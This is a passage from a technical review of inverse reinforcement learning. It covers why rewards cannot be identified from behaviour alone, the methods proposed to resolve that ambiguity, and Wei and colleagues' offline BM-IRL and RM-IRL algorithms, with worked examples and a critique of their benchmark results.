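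For the walker at the corner, the near café is worth 5 and the canal path 5.76. Let *h* be 5 on the path and 0 everywhere else. The new reward for setting off along the canal is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the new reward for going on averages 6.4 − 5 = 1.4. The path is still worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 1.4 = 5.76, so a walker who wants the far café's coffee behaves identically to one who mostly enjoys setting off along the canal.

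Suppose a flood then closes the path just past the first bend half the time, and anyone who meets the barrier goes without coffee. Both walkers know this. For the coffee lover, the path is now worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 6.4 = 2.88, so the near café is better. For the canal lover, it is worth 4.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 × 1.4 = 5.13, so the path is still better. An observer who had watched either walker every dry day for years could not have predicted which way that walker would go.

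Economists often remove this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in every state. In a study of serial fiction that Rawat and Rust describe, the researchers made the seemingly reasonable choice to set the reward for abandoning a story at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that such an assumption is far from harmless. If it is wrong, the model still fits the behaviour perfectly, and the error may show up only when the model is used to predict what people do under new conditions.

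### Trading rewards against beliefs

If the person may have false beliefs, the other unknowns return, and rewards can compensate for them exactly. An action's value *Q* is still its reward plus γ times the average value *V* of the next state, but the average now uses the probabilities in the person's internal model. If the believed probabilities change by Δ*P*, the value changes by γ times the sum of Δ*P* × *V*. The following change in reward cancels it:

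$$\Delta R(s,a) = -\gamma\sum_{s'}\Delta P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

Every *Q* then stays the same. *V* depends only on the *Q* values, whether they are hard or soft, and so do a Boltzmann agent's choices, so neither changes.

For example, two people are deciding whether to apply for a job. Getting the job leads to a state worth 10, failing leads to one worth 0, and γ is 0.9. The first person puts the chance of success at 0.5 and doesn't mind filling in the form, so they value applying at 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5. The second puts the chance at 0.8 but hates the form, which has a reward of −2.7 for them, so they also value applying at 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 2.7 = 4.5.

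If both learn that the true chance is 0.5, the value of applying stays at 4.5 for the applicant who already thought so and falls to 1.8 for the optimist. If staying put is worth 3, only the optimist gives up. Someone who wanted to help would have to know which applicant was which, since a shorter form would help only the optimist.

This cancellation fails if rewards can depend only on the state, because the reward then can't offset changes in belief that differ between actions. But people often care about the actions they take as well as the states they reach. Wei and colleagues instead choose between such explanations with their accuracy prior, which favours internal models that fit the recorded outcomes.

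### A planner for every reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat both the person's reward function and their way of planning as unknown. They define a planner as any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer knows the person's policy perfectly and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it. Every reward function has such a planner, because one planner ignores the reward and always returns the person's policy.

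Whatever a helper in this position does, some reward function that fits the behaviour makes the loss at least half the worst possible loss. For example, with two options, each worth between −1 and 1, choosing one outright risks a loss of 2, and tossing a coin to decide risks an average loss of 1.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out implausible ones, such as a planner that ignores rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so this program can't be much shorter than the shortest one that describes the policy alone. Two implausible explanations come close to that minimum, because each needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code. One pairs a reward of zero with a planner that ignores it. The other pairs a planner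 that always takes the largest immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for anything else.

Reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner also leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged. For example, a person who tries hard to stay alive behaves exactly like one who wants to die and always picks the worst means to that end. The reversal hardly lengthens the program, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

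These results hold for any programming language in which such operations are short. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the silly ones. It would have to specify how strongly each bias affects each choice and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and change their own minds, which suggests that the policy alone doesn't determine which choices are rational. Preferring simpler explanations would steer the observer towards the silly ones if the sensible explanation is much longer, and would give almost no help even if it isn't.

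People still judge what others want all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that these assumptions cannot have come from observation alone. In Bayesian theory of mind, such assumptions enter through the prior over ways of planning. Ramachandran and Amir allow only one way of planning, while Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow a range of search budgets. Because of the theorem, researchers need a reason for these choices beyond a good fit to behaviour, though the theorem doesn't show that the choices are wrong.

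### Learning how people err

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested how much an observer can infer with weaker assumptions. In their example, a student expects a paper to take two weeks and starts it a month early, but misses the deadline because the work takes longer than expected. An observer who instead attributed the missed deadline to a preference for short-term rewards might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. A program acting on this inference might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

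Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the person's planning instead of choosing a bias in advance. They assumed that people plan in the same way across similar tasks. That assumption alone cannot identify the rewards, because a planner that consistently minimises the negated reward behaves just like one that consistently maximises the reward. One version of their program therefore also learned from tasks with known rewards. Another began with a planner trained to imitate an optimal agent, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together.

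The demonstrators were simulated agents in 14-by-14 grids. One was optimal, five had biases such as short-sightedness or overconfidence, and six were noisy versions of these. The table shows how much true reward a perfect planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum.

| Observer's planner | Average over 12 demonstrators | Optimal demonstrator | Optimal plus Boltzmann noise |
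|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal choices | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann choices | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network, learned from known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network, learned from a near-optimal start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Network, learned without that start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact calculation, no network | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

On average, learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one. Without either known rewards or a near-optimal planner to start from, the program recovered almost nothing useful, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

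Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from using an approximate neural planner is much larger than the benefit of learning biases. Their results support this only for demonstrators without random noise, where the exact calculation beat the version with known rewards in all six cases. With noisy demonstrators, the exact calculation lost in five of six cases, sometimes badly. The task also limited the harm from systematic biases, because a biased agent that eventually reaches the best square still reveals where it is, and an observer who knows its location can earn nearly the full reward.

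### Watching the same wants in different worlds

Another remedy is to observe the agent in more than one environment. In the flood example, a single flooded day distinguishes the coffee lover from the canal lover, which dry days can't do. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that two environments are typically enough. The behaviour in each environment fits a different family of shaped rewards. If the environments differ in the right way, the two families share only the true reward, apart from an added constant, which never affects choices in problems of this kind.

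Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also study two experts who share the same rewards and surroundings but discount the future differently. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, the canal path is worth 3.2 to the coffee lover and 5.2 to the canal lover, so an impatient walker's choice of path would reveal which reward is right without any flood.

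An observer who can design the environments needs few of them. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an algorithm for which the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of *d*/ε, where *d* is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. Going from a thousand states to a million therefore at most about doubles the number of environments. However, the observer must be able to place the agent in any environment, which is rarely possible with people.

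Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider the more realistic case in which the observer has a fixed set of environments and demonstrations are hard to obtain. In their method, the observer first tries the environments in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward, then repeatedly requests a demonstration in whichever environment it expects to learn most from about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that matter for acting well in at least one of the environments.

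One test used a set of 100 random mazes with three possible goals. The researchers measured how much reward an agent would lose in the worst maze by following the inferred reward instead of the true one. Choosing mazes actively from the start did as well with 20 demonstrations as taking them in turn did with 100. The version with an initial round of exploration needed about 60 demonstrations to catch up, so the exploration that the mathematical guarantee requires slowed learning in this test.

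The method often chose mazes with no solution. When the agent couldn't reach any goal but had room to move, it wandered at random, which showed that it was indifferent between the ordinary squares.

Another test used ten training environments that differed to varying degrees and measured the worst loss across 1,000 new environments. After 100 demonstrations, the worst loss was 0.126 when the observer actively chose environments from the start, 0.196 when it took them in turn, and 0.244 when it used only one. More demonstrations would not remove all of the loss, because some parts of the reward may matter in a new environment without affecting behaviour in any of the training environments.

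These results depend on knowing how the demonstrator plans. Villin and colleagues assume an expert who is optimal apart from a known amount of randomness, and show that the error grows the further the expert falls short of this. The expert also knows each maze. A person who didn't know that a maze had no solution would search its corners, and the observer might conclude that they liked corners. Changing the environment removes the ambiguity caused by reward shaping, but it helps with false beliefs only if the observer can tell what the person believes about the new environment. It also doesn't answer Armstrong and Mindermann's objection, because a planner that ignores rewards can reproduce a person's behaviour in any number of environments.

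### Starting from known rewards

If an observer knows which squares someone wants, and that person consistently walks towards them, the observer can rule out the mirror-image explanation that the person is planning to minimise reward. Reddy and colleagues used known goals in this way to learn what people believed about the controls of a game.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, skip the model of the person altogether. They collect examples of behaviour together with the rewards behind it, and train a network to go directly from one to the other. Given some recorded behaviour τ and a state *s*, the network *f* predicts the reward in that state, and training minimises the average squared error:

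$$\min_f\; \mathbb{E}\big[(f(\tau,s) - R(s))^2\big]$$

The best possible estimate of a person's reward from their behaviour is the average reward among people who behave the same way. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the network converges to this average, and that acting on it earns the highest expected reward possible from knowing the behaviour alone. The proof requires bounded returns, a sufficiently flexible network, training that finds the best fit, and labelled examples from all parts of the environment. Most importantly, the new behaviour must come from the same mixture of people and goals as the training data.

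This guarantee doesn't remove the ambiguity. If half the walkers on the canal want coffee and half want the view, the network will output the average of the two rewards for every walker. But it learns from the labels how common each goal is, which no amount of unlabelled walking could reveal.

The method worked well in simulations. In one test, a robot arm had to pick up an object and move it to a target, but in the demonstrations the arm only reached towards the target and picked nothing up. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the target, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitate the demonstrator scored zero or less. The method also came close to the maximum for every type of demonstrator in Shah and colleagues' grid worlds, so it is possible to learn about biases without the loss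 that approximate planning caused in their work.

The method needed many labels, though. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, each with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 states with known rewards. Reducing this to 80 tasks with 100 labelled states each lowered the score from 0.78 to 0.02 in a version of the pick-up task with misleading demonstrations. Where labels were missing, the network sometimes inferred high rewards in the wrong places, and the robot learned to exploit these errors.

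In a simulation, researchers know each agent's goal because they set it. They can also assign goals to people, but then they have to assume that participants fully adopt those goals and pursue them the same way they pursue their own. Someone might take more care over an experimenter's task than over making their own lunch.

Sometimes the reward is fairly obvious without an experiment. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, who assume that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With the reward fixed, the direction of each serve is evidence of how the player thinks serving left or right affects the chance of winning. The researchers attribute poor choices to distorted beliefs.

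Fixing the reward still isn't enough. In the example with 10 states and 4 actions, the person's beliefs would still contain 360 free numbers, while the policy has only 30. The tennis study therefore also restricts the form beliefs can take. Its reward is plausible, but if some players also want to save energy or avoid an embarrassing double fault, the method will attribute part of the effect of those wishes to a false belief about serving.

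### What a slightly wrong model costs

Any practical model of a person will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how quickly the errors grow. Schwarzer and colleagues report that *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proved that a wrong model of behaviour almost always leads to a wrong reward function. However, a wrong reward function can still lead to the right actions. With unlimited data, an observer who assumes Boltzmann choices will identify the optimal policies correctly only if the person takes the optimal actions most often.

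This condition makes sense because the Boltzmann observer assumes that whatever someone does most often in a state is the best thing to do there. Occasional random slips therefore don't mislead the observer in the long run, but a persistent false belief can, as in the earlier example with two cafés.

An observer can identify the best action and still be badly wrong about how much the person cares. Suppose someone picks the better of two options nine times in ten, however large the difference in reward. An observer who assumes Boltzmann choices with β = 1 will always infer a difference of log 9, or about 2.2, whether the true difference is 0.1 or 10. This observer could choose correctly between the two options for the person, but could not work out how much money or time the better one is worth to them.

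Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how error in the model of the person affects error in the inferred reward. In the worst case, as Schwarzer and colleagues summarise it, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the reward's parameters when actions are continuous, like the angle of a steering wheel. Under assumptions that Hong and colleagues consider reasonable, however, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error. They tested their theory on control tasks with simulated and human data.

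In a Boltzmann choice between two options, the same small modelling error can be harmless or serious. With β = 1, the inferred difference in value is the logarithm of the odds. If the error shifts the apparent probability of choosing the better option from 0.500 to 0.509, the inferred difference changes by 0.04. A shift of the same size from 0.990 to 0.999 changes it by 2.3. When someone almost always makes the same choice, further changes in reward barely affect their behaviour, so a small error in the noise model causes a large error in the inferred reward.

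An observer who correctly models an agent's errors can also learn more about its preferences than if the agent were perfectly rational. *Human irrationality* gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational agent keeps away from the hole whatever the rewards are worth, so an observer learns nothing about which is larger. An overly optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows about the optimism can infer which one it prefers.

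### Predicting people and knowing what they want

An observer who only needs to predict what someone will do in a familiar setting can copy their policy, and needn't worry about which explanation is right. Comparing other ways of behaving by the person's own standards takes more, but doesn't always require the true reward. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that the logarithm of the policy can stand in for it:

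$$R_0(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s)$$

With this reward and β = 1, the soft value of every state is the logarithm of the sum of the action probabilities, which is log 1 = 0. Future states therefore add nothing to the value of an action, and the agent takes each action as often as the person did. This reward only restates the behaviour, but it is also a shaped version of the true reward. Shaping changes the value of every policy by the same amount from a given starting point, so this reward gives the correct differences in value between policies.

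A hospital could use this to compare two treatment rules by its doctors' priorities without working out what they are. The calculation assumes that the doctors follow the soft choice model, that the hospital knows their discount factor, and that the effects of treatments don't change. If most of the doctors shared a false belief about a drug, a hospital using this calculation would mistake their error for a preference.

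To describe the priorities themselves, the observer needs a further convention, such as setting the reward for giving no treatment to zero. Van der Laan and colleagues allow a broader convention, in which the observer fixes the average reward in each state under some reference policy. Two hospitals using different conventions could report different rewards for the same doctors, and both sets of rewards would fit the records perfectly.

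If the effects of treatment change, the stand-in may no longer rank the rules correctly, just as the two walkers' rewards diverged in the flood. Predicting behaviour accurately under new conditions doesn't show that an inferred reward is correct. Shah and colleagues moved the walls in their grids, kept the rewards the same, and checked how well each method predicted the demonstrators' next moves. For the optimal demonstrator, the program that had learned without known rewards or a near-optimal start predicted best, at 72.4 per cent. The exact calculation scored 25.7 per cent, partly because several moves are often equally good. But a competent planner would have earned 98.1 per cent of the maximum using the exact calculation's rewards, and only 2.6 per cent using the better predictor's. The better predictor's planner and rewards were both wrong, but their errors cancelled out as long as they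 were used together.

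## Wei and colleagues: estimating an expert's reward and world model together

Suppose a company wants to train a delivery robot from recordings of someone's walks along the canal. The robot can't practise on the real canal, and nobody has built a simulator of it, so it must learn from the recordings alone. Researchers call this offline learning. It is most useful in fields such as medicine and driving, where trial and error could hurt people. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CLARE*, define offline IRL as inferring a reward function from a fixed dataset, with no trials in the environment and no information about rewards. The dataset usually combines a small set of expert demonstrations with a larger set of more varied and often worse behaviour, which helps to reveal how the environment responds.

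The main difficulty is covariate shift, a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the trained program encounters. The walker always keeps to the path, so no recording shows what happens on the frozen canal beside it. A small steering error may take the robot somewhere the recordings don't cover, where it is likely to make larger errors.

Many offline methods work in two stages. They first fit a model of the transition probabilities to the recordings, then hold it fixed and use it as a simulator while they infer the reward. If the model wrongly predicted that the ice on the canal would hold, a program searching for the best route would find a shortcut across it. Searching for high values tends to find the places where a model is too optimistic, a problem called model exploitation. Inferred rewards can go wrong in the same way, since the recordings don't show how the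 expert would have valued being on the ice.

### Three ways to keep a robot off the ice

The methods that Wei and colleagues built on or competed with all add some caution, but they add it in different places.

In *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023) present ML-IRL, which trains several neural networks to predict what each action leads to and subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the predictions are uncertain. It then alternates between improving the learner's policy inside the learned model and adjusting the reward, raising it for what the expert did and lowering it for what the learner does. The researchers prove that their objective is accurate given enough data on the situations and actions that occur in the expert's own behaviour, so the recordings don't have to cover everything.

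CLARE builds the caution into the inferred reward. It raises the reward on expert data and lowers it on whatever the learner does inside the model. It also raises the reward on other recorded behaviour, according to a weight for each state and action. Yue and colleagues derive the weights from a bound on how much worse the learner could do than the expert.

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, change the model's predictions instead. Their method, RAMBO, is for problems where the recordings include rewards, so it isn't an IRL method, but Wei and colleagues rely on it heavily. It treats planning as a game against the transition model:

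$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\hat P\in\mathcal M}\;V^{\pi}_{\hat P}$$

Here π is the learner's policy and *V* is its value if the world works as the model $\hat P$ predicts. The set 𝓜 contains every model whose predictions are close, on average over the recordings, to those of the best-fitting model, whatever it predicts about anything else. The program alternates between improving the policy and changing the model to make that policy do worse. With high probability the real environment is in the set, so the policy should do at least as well in reality as in the worst model.

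In the canal example, ML-IRL would subtract a penalty from the reward for stepping onto the ice because its networks' predictions of the outcome are uncertain. CLARE would infer a low reward for being on the ice, and RAMBO would predict that the ice breaks.

### One objective for rewards and beliefs

Wei and colleagues keep adjusting the transition model while they infer the reward. Drawing on theory of mind, they treat an expert's choices as evidence about how the expert thinks the world works. For example, someone who never cuts across the ice may well think it is thin. In an early version of the work, presented at a 2023 workshop as *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning Through Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues note that the expert's internal model may be inaccurate.

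The objective has two terms for every recorded step, in which the expert was in state *s*, took action *a* and arrived in state *s'*:

$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\mathbb E_{(s,a,s')}\Big[\log\hat\pi(a\mid s;\theta)\;+\;\lambda\,\log\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\Big]$$

θ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the reward function and the internal model $\hat P$. The policy $\hat\pi$ is what an agent with that reward and that internal model would do, using soft values with β = 1. The first term is therefore high when the reward and the internal model together make the expert's actions probable.

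The second term, the accuracy prior, is high when the internal model gives a high probability to what happened next, and λ sets its weight. Suppose that, at one recorded step, the expert's action has a probability of 0.9 and the outcome a probability of 0.5. The first term is −0.11, and the second is −0.35 with λ = 0.5 but −6.9 with λ = 10. At the higher λ, improving the prediction matters far more than improving the explanation of the choice.

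Wei and colleagues estimate only the most probable combination of reward and internal model, though they note that standard methods could approximate the whole posterior. A single estimate doesn't show whether a very different combination explains the behaviour almost as well.

To improve the score, a program has to know how a small change in θ would affect the probability of the expert's actions:

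$$\nabla\log\hat\pi(a\mid s)=\nabla Q(s,a)-\sum_{\tilde a}\hat\pi(\tilde a\mid s)\,\nabla Q(s,\tilde a)$$

An action becomes more probable only if its value rises by more than the average value of the actions that the agent might take. A change in the reward function alters *Q* through every reward that the agent expects to collect later, so the program simulates the future after the action and adds up the discounted effects. A change in the internal model alters *Q* by making valuable states more or less likely along the way:

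$$\nabla_{\hat P}\,Q(s,a)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t+1}\sum_{s'}V(s')\,\nabla\hat P(s'\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

The expectation is over simulated futures that start with action *a* in state *s*. An optimistic belief can therefore raise an action's value just as a higher reward can, as with the two job applicants. This is why the objective needs a second term.

### Why a high λ means planning for the worst

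Wei and colleagues' main theoretical result is that caution like RAMBO's emerges from this objective when λ is high, without a separate penalty. Using a result from Zeng and colleagues, they split the discounted log probability of the expert's actions into three parts:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big]\;-\;\mathbb E\big[V(s_0)\big]\;+\;\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\big(\mathbb E_{\hat P}V(s')-\mathbb E_{P}V(s')\big)\Big]$$

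The outer expectations are over the expert's real trajectories. The first part is the inferred reward that the expert collected. The second part, *V*(*s*₀), is subtracted from it and is the reward the learner would expect to earn from the same starting point inside the model. The last part measures how much better the outcomes predicted by the internal model are than what actually followed the expert's actions.

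If λ is close to zero, the last part encourages optimism, because the program can make the expert's choices look more sensible by assuming that the expert expected them to lead somewhere better than they did. If λ is high, the internal model has to agree with the recorded outcomes, so the last part is close to zero. Changing the internal model can then improve the score only by lowering *V*(*s*₀). Since the model's predictions about recorded situations can no longer change freely, the program makes the learner's prospects as poor as it can everywhere outside the recordings.

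The frozen canal is a small example of this. Suppose, with β = 1 and the rewards held fixed, that the path is worth 5, and that crossing the ice is worth 7 if it holds and 0 if it breaks. If the internal model predicts that the ice holds, the soft value at the start is log(*e*⁵ + *e*⁷) = 7.13, and the walker would choose the path only 12 per cent of the time. If the model predicts that the ice breaks, the soft value drops to 5.01, and the walker would choose the path 99 per cent of the time. The walker always chose the path, so predicting that the ice breaks explains the recordings much better. This prediction doesn't make the model less accurate on the recordings, because none of them shows anyone on the ice.

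So the worst-case prediction is also an inference about the walker, who presumably had some reason to stay off the ice. The inference could be wrong, since the walker might never have thought of crossing. In that case, a robot that stays off the ice won't fall in, but it will miss a good shortcut.

In practice, λ can also be too high. Wei and colleagues split it into two weights, λ₁ for the part that changes values and λ₂ for accuracy, and report that a small λ₁ leads to severe model exploitation. In theory, the slightest pressure towards pessimism is enough to determine predictions that the recordings leave open, but a program with a limited number of training steps needs more.

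### The two algorithms

The full algorithm is BM-IRL, for Bayesian model-based IRL. In the version for simulated robots, it works as follows:

1. Fit seven neural networks to the recorded transitions and keep the five that best predict transitions held back for testing. Each simulated step uses one of the five at random.
2. Improve the learner's policy under the current reward, using recorded and simulated transitions in equal parts.
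3. Draw recorded states together with the expert's actions there, and simulate what would follow if the learner then took over. Also simulate what would follow if the learner chose the initial action itself.
4. Take one small step that raises the reward along the simulations that begin with the expert's action and lowers it along the others.
5. Take 50 small steps on the internal model. They make valuable states more likely after the expert's actions and less likely after the learner's, while keeping the recorded outcomes probable.
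6. Go back to step 2.

The program can't sum over every possible next state of a robot, so in step 5 it samples some of them. It makes a sampled state more probable if its value is above the model's expected value, and less probable if it is below.

RM-IRL (robust model-based IRL) is a simpler version for high λ. It raises the reward on recorded stretches of the expert's behaviour and lowers it on simulated stretches from the same starting states, without simulating what follows the expert's actions. It adjusts the internal model only in ways that worsen the learner's prospects, subject to keeping the model accurate. This is essentially how RAMBO trains a model, but with an inferred reward instead of a known one. Wei and colleagues built both algorithms on RAMBO's published code. In the robot tests, both use λ₁ = 0.01 and λ₂ = 1, roughly equivalent to λ = 100.

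### What the performance bound guarantees

Wei and colleagues also prove a limit on how far the learner's performance in the real environment can differ from the expert's:

$$|J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon_{\pi}}{1-\gamma}\;+\;\frac{\gamma\,(C+1)\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{2\,\varepsilon_{P}}$$

*J* is the total discounted reward, including the bonus for varied behaviour that comes from soft values. The policy error ε*_π* is the average negative log probability that the learner gives to the expert's actions. The model error ε*_P* is the average difference between the true probabilities of outcomes and those the model predicts, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. *C* limits how many times more often the learner may be in any situation than the expert is. *R*_max is the largest possible reward, plus an allowance for the bonus.

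Putting in numbers shows how loose the limit is. Take γ = 0.99, the value in the robot tests, with *C* = 1, *R*_max = 1 and a model error of 0.0002. An error of that size is tiny, about what one gets by believing that a fair coin lands heads 51 per cent of the time. The term for the model error is then

$$\frac{0.99\times 2\times 1}{0.01^2}\times\sqrt{0.0004}=396 .$$

With rewards between −1 and 1, however, no policy can earn more than 100 or less than −100 in total, so the gap can never exceed 200. The theorem therefore adds no information here. The model error would have to fall below about 0.00005 for this term to drop below 200, and to about 0.0000005 for it to guarantee a gap of at most 20.

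These numbers also rest on favourable assumptions. *C* equals 1 only if the learner is in every situation exactly as often as the expert. If the learner reaches a situation that the expert never does, *C* is infinite, so the theorem assumes limited covariate shift, which is what an offline method has to achieve. Even a perfect copy of the expert can have a nonzero policy error. If the expert chooses evenly between two actions in every state, a learner that does the same has a policy error of log 2, which adds 69 to the bound. Finally, the proof measures performance by the inferred reward, so a learner could satisfy the bound and still do badly by the expert's true reward.

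The formula shows why long tasks are hard to learn from a model. With γ = 0.99, it multiplies the policy error by 100 but the square root of the model error by about 10,000. Wei and colleagues conclude that earlier methods of joint estimation, which don't explicitly encourage an accurate model, cannot be expected to perform well in general. That may be true, but the formula can't establish it, because it gives only an upper limit on the loss and the actual loss could still be small.

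### A grid with and without the accuracy prior

To see what λ does, Wei and colleagues used a 5-by-5 grid in which the expert walks from the lower left corner to the upper right. They ran BM-IRL on 100 recorded trajectories of 50 steps each, with λ at 0.001, 0.5 and 10. They also ran a two-stage method that fixed its transition model before inferring the reward. They represented the reward as the probability that each square is the target, so the right answer is a probability of 1 for the upper right corner.

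| Method | Probability of the true target | Target and the two squares beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| BM-IRL, λ = 0.001 | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| BM-IRL, λ = 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| BM-IRL, λ = 10 | 0.41 | 0.89 |

All four runs put the highest probability on the right corner, but only the two with a substantial λ kept nearly all of the probability near that corner. Raising λ from 0.5 to 10 brought no further improvement.

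The internal models were wrong in the way the theory predicts. The grid doesn't allow diagonal moves, but with λ = 0.001 the simulated trajectories contained many, mostly towards the goal. The method had fitted the expert's behaviour with an internal model in which the expert could reach the goal faster than is actually possible. The two-stage model also produced illegal moves, but in no particular direction. Illegal moves became rarer with higher λ.

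Wei and colleagues describe the run with λ = 0.001 as roughly equivalent to Herman and colleagues' method. The comparison seems a little unfair, because Herman and colleagues counted recorded outcomes at full weight in their experiments, which is closer to λ = 1.

This expert knew exactly how the grid works, so the high-λ runs started from a correct assumption. Nobody ran the equally informative test with an expert who really believed in diagonal moves. With such an expert, the low-λ model's optimistic shortcuts might have been the right answer.

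### Simulated robots

The larger tests used three simulated robots from MuJoCo, a physics simulator: HalfCheetah, which runs; Hopper, which hops on one leg; and Walker2D, which walks on two. The data came from D4RL, a public collection for testing offline methods. Each test used ten expert trajectories and a separate set of transitions for learning how the robot moves. These transitions came in three kinds. According to *Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024), the "medium" data come from a partly trained program, the "medium-replay" data from a program's attempts while it was learning to reach that level, and the "medium-expert" data are half medium and half expert. Wei and colleagues trained each algorithm five times, with different random seeds, on each of the nine combinations of robot and data, and tested each result for ten episodes.

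Between them, their two algorithms had the best score in six of the nine settings, and one of them was very close to the best in two more. In the ninth, HalfCheetah with medium-replay data, ML-IRL clearly beat both. Wei and colleagues think the recordings there covered too little of the expert's behaviour, so worst-case training made the learner too cautious. Most methods did about equally well on Hopper, but on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, ML-IRL and both new algorithms did far better than CLARE and two methods that imitate the expert directly.

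Six wins in nine is a decent result, but the comparison favoured the new algorithms in some respects. Wei and colleagues tested two algorithms and counted the better one against each rival. They also took the rivals' scores from Zeng and colleagues' paper rather than rerunning the methods. The table in that paper is for 5,000 expert demonstrations. If each of these is a single time step, the rivals learned from about five full episodes, half as many as BM-IRL and RM-IRL had.

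CLARE's results show how much such comparisons can depend on who runs the method. Yue and colleagues reported large gains over existing methods, especially on small datasets. But in Zeng and colleagues' tests, CLARE earned between 437 and 841 points on HalfCheetah, where the expert earned 12,175. They attribute the low scores to CLARE matching the expert data and the other recordings together, which leads it to copy mediocre behaviour when expert data are scarce.

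BM-IRL beat RM-IRL in seven of the nine settings. Wei and colleagues expected this, because BM-IRL keeps the part of the objective that RM-IRL drops. But BM-IRL also trained for 500 rounds instead of 300 and used larger batches of simulations, so the extra training may account for some of its lead.

BM-IRL was also less stable. During training, its performance could swing between nearly optimal and mediocre, which produced a low and highly variable score on Hopper with medium data. Wei and colleagues attribute this to noisy estimates from comparing two sets of simulations, and to the internal model changing while the learner trains in it. They point out that BM-IRL's peak in that test was as good as RM-IRL's, but in a truly offline setting nobody can test the robot to find out which version was the peak. Hopper and Walker2D also worked only with much longer simulated runs than HalfCheetah,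 40 steps instead of 5, and an engineer with only recordings would struggle to choose the right length.

### Scores since 2023

Wei and colleagues described their results as better than the state of the art, meaning the offline IRL methods of 2023. They published their scores as bar charts without exact figures, and later work has mostly compared itself with ML-IRL instead. The best match is Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, who infer a whole distribution of possible rewards for each action instead of a single number. With medium-expert data, the average points per episode were:

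| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLARE | 623 | 3,350 | 960 |
| ML-IRL | 11,231 | 3,347 | 4,201 |
| Distributional IRL | 7,779 | 3,411 | 4,570 |
| Expert | 12,175 | 3,512 | 5,384 |

Distributional IRL used less data than ML-IRL in this comparison, and scored 11,239 on HalfCheetah with the same amount. Its leads on Hopper and Walker2D are smaller than the usual variation between runs. Offline IRL has therefore improved little on these tasks since 2023, partly because scores were already close to the expert's.

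The newer method's advantage was much larger when the expert avoided risk. Feiyang Wu and colleagues added rare, heavy penalties for risky movements such as running too fast, and trained experts to avoid them. On HalfCheetah their method earned 3,469 points, close to the expert's 3,540, while ML-IRL earned only 826. They attribute ML-IRL's failure to its transition model, which was trained on recordings of programs that did not avoid the risk and so fitted the cautious expert's behaviour badly. BM-IRL was designed to adjust its transition model to the expert, so its results would have been interesting, but neither comparison includes it.

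Other recent scores are harder to compare. Park (2025), in *BiCQL-ML*, avoids using a transition model, arguing that ML-IRL's transition model makes that method unstable and slow. With a single expert trajectory, Park's method did best on three of four robots, but the comparison leaves out ML-IRL, CLARE and BM-IRL, and the final policies were trained in the simulator. *Conditional Flow Models for Offline Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a score of 64 on HalfCheetah with medium data, where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert, using the true rewards. ML-IRL's 2023 result also comes to 64 on this scale, but it used expert demonstrations instead of rewards.

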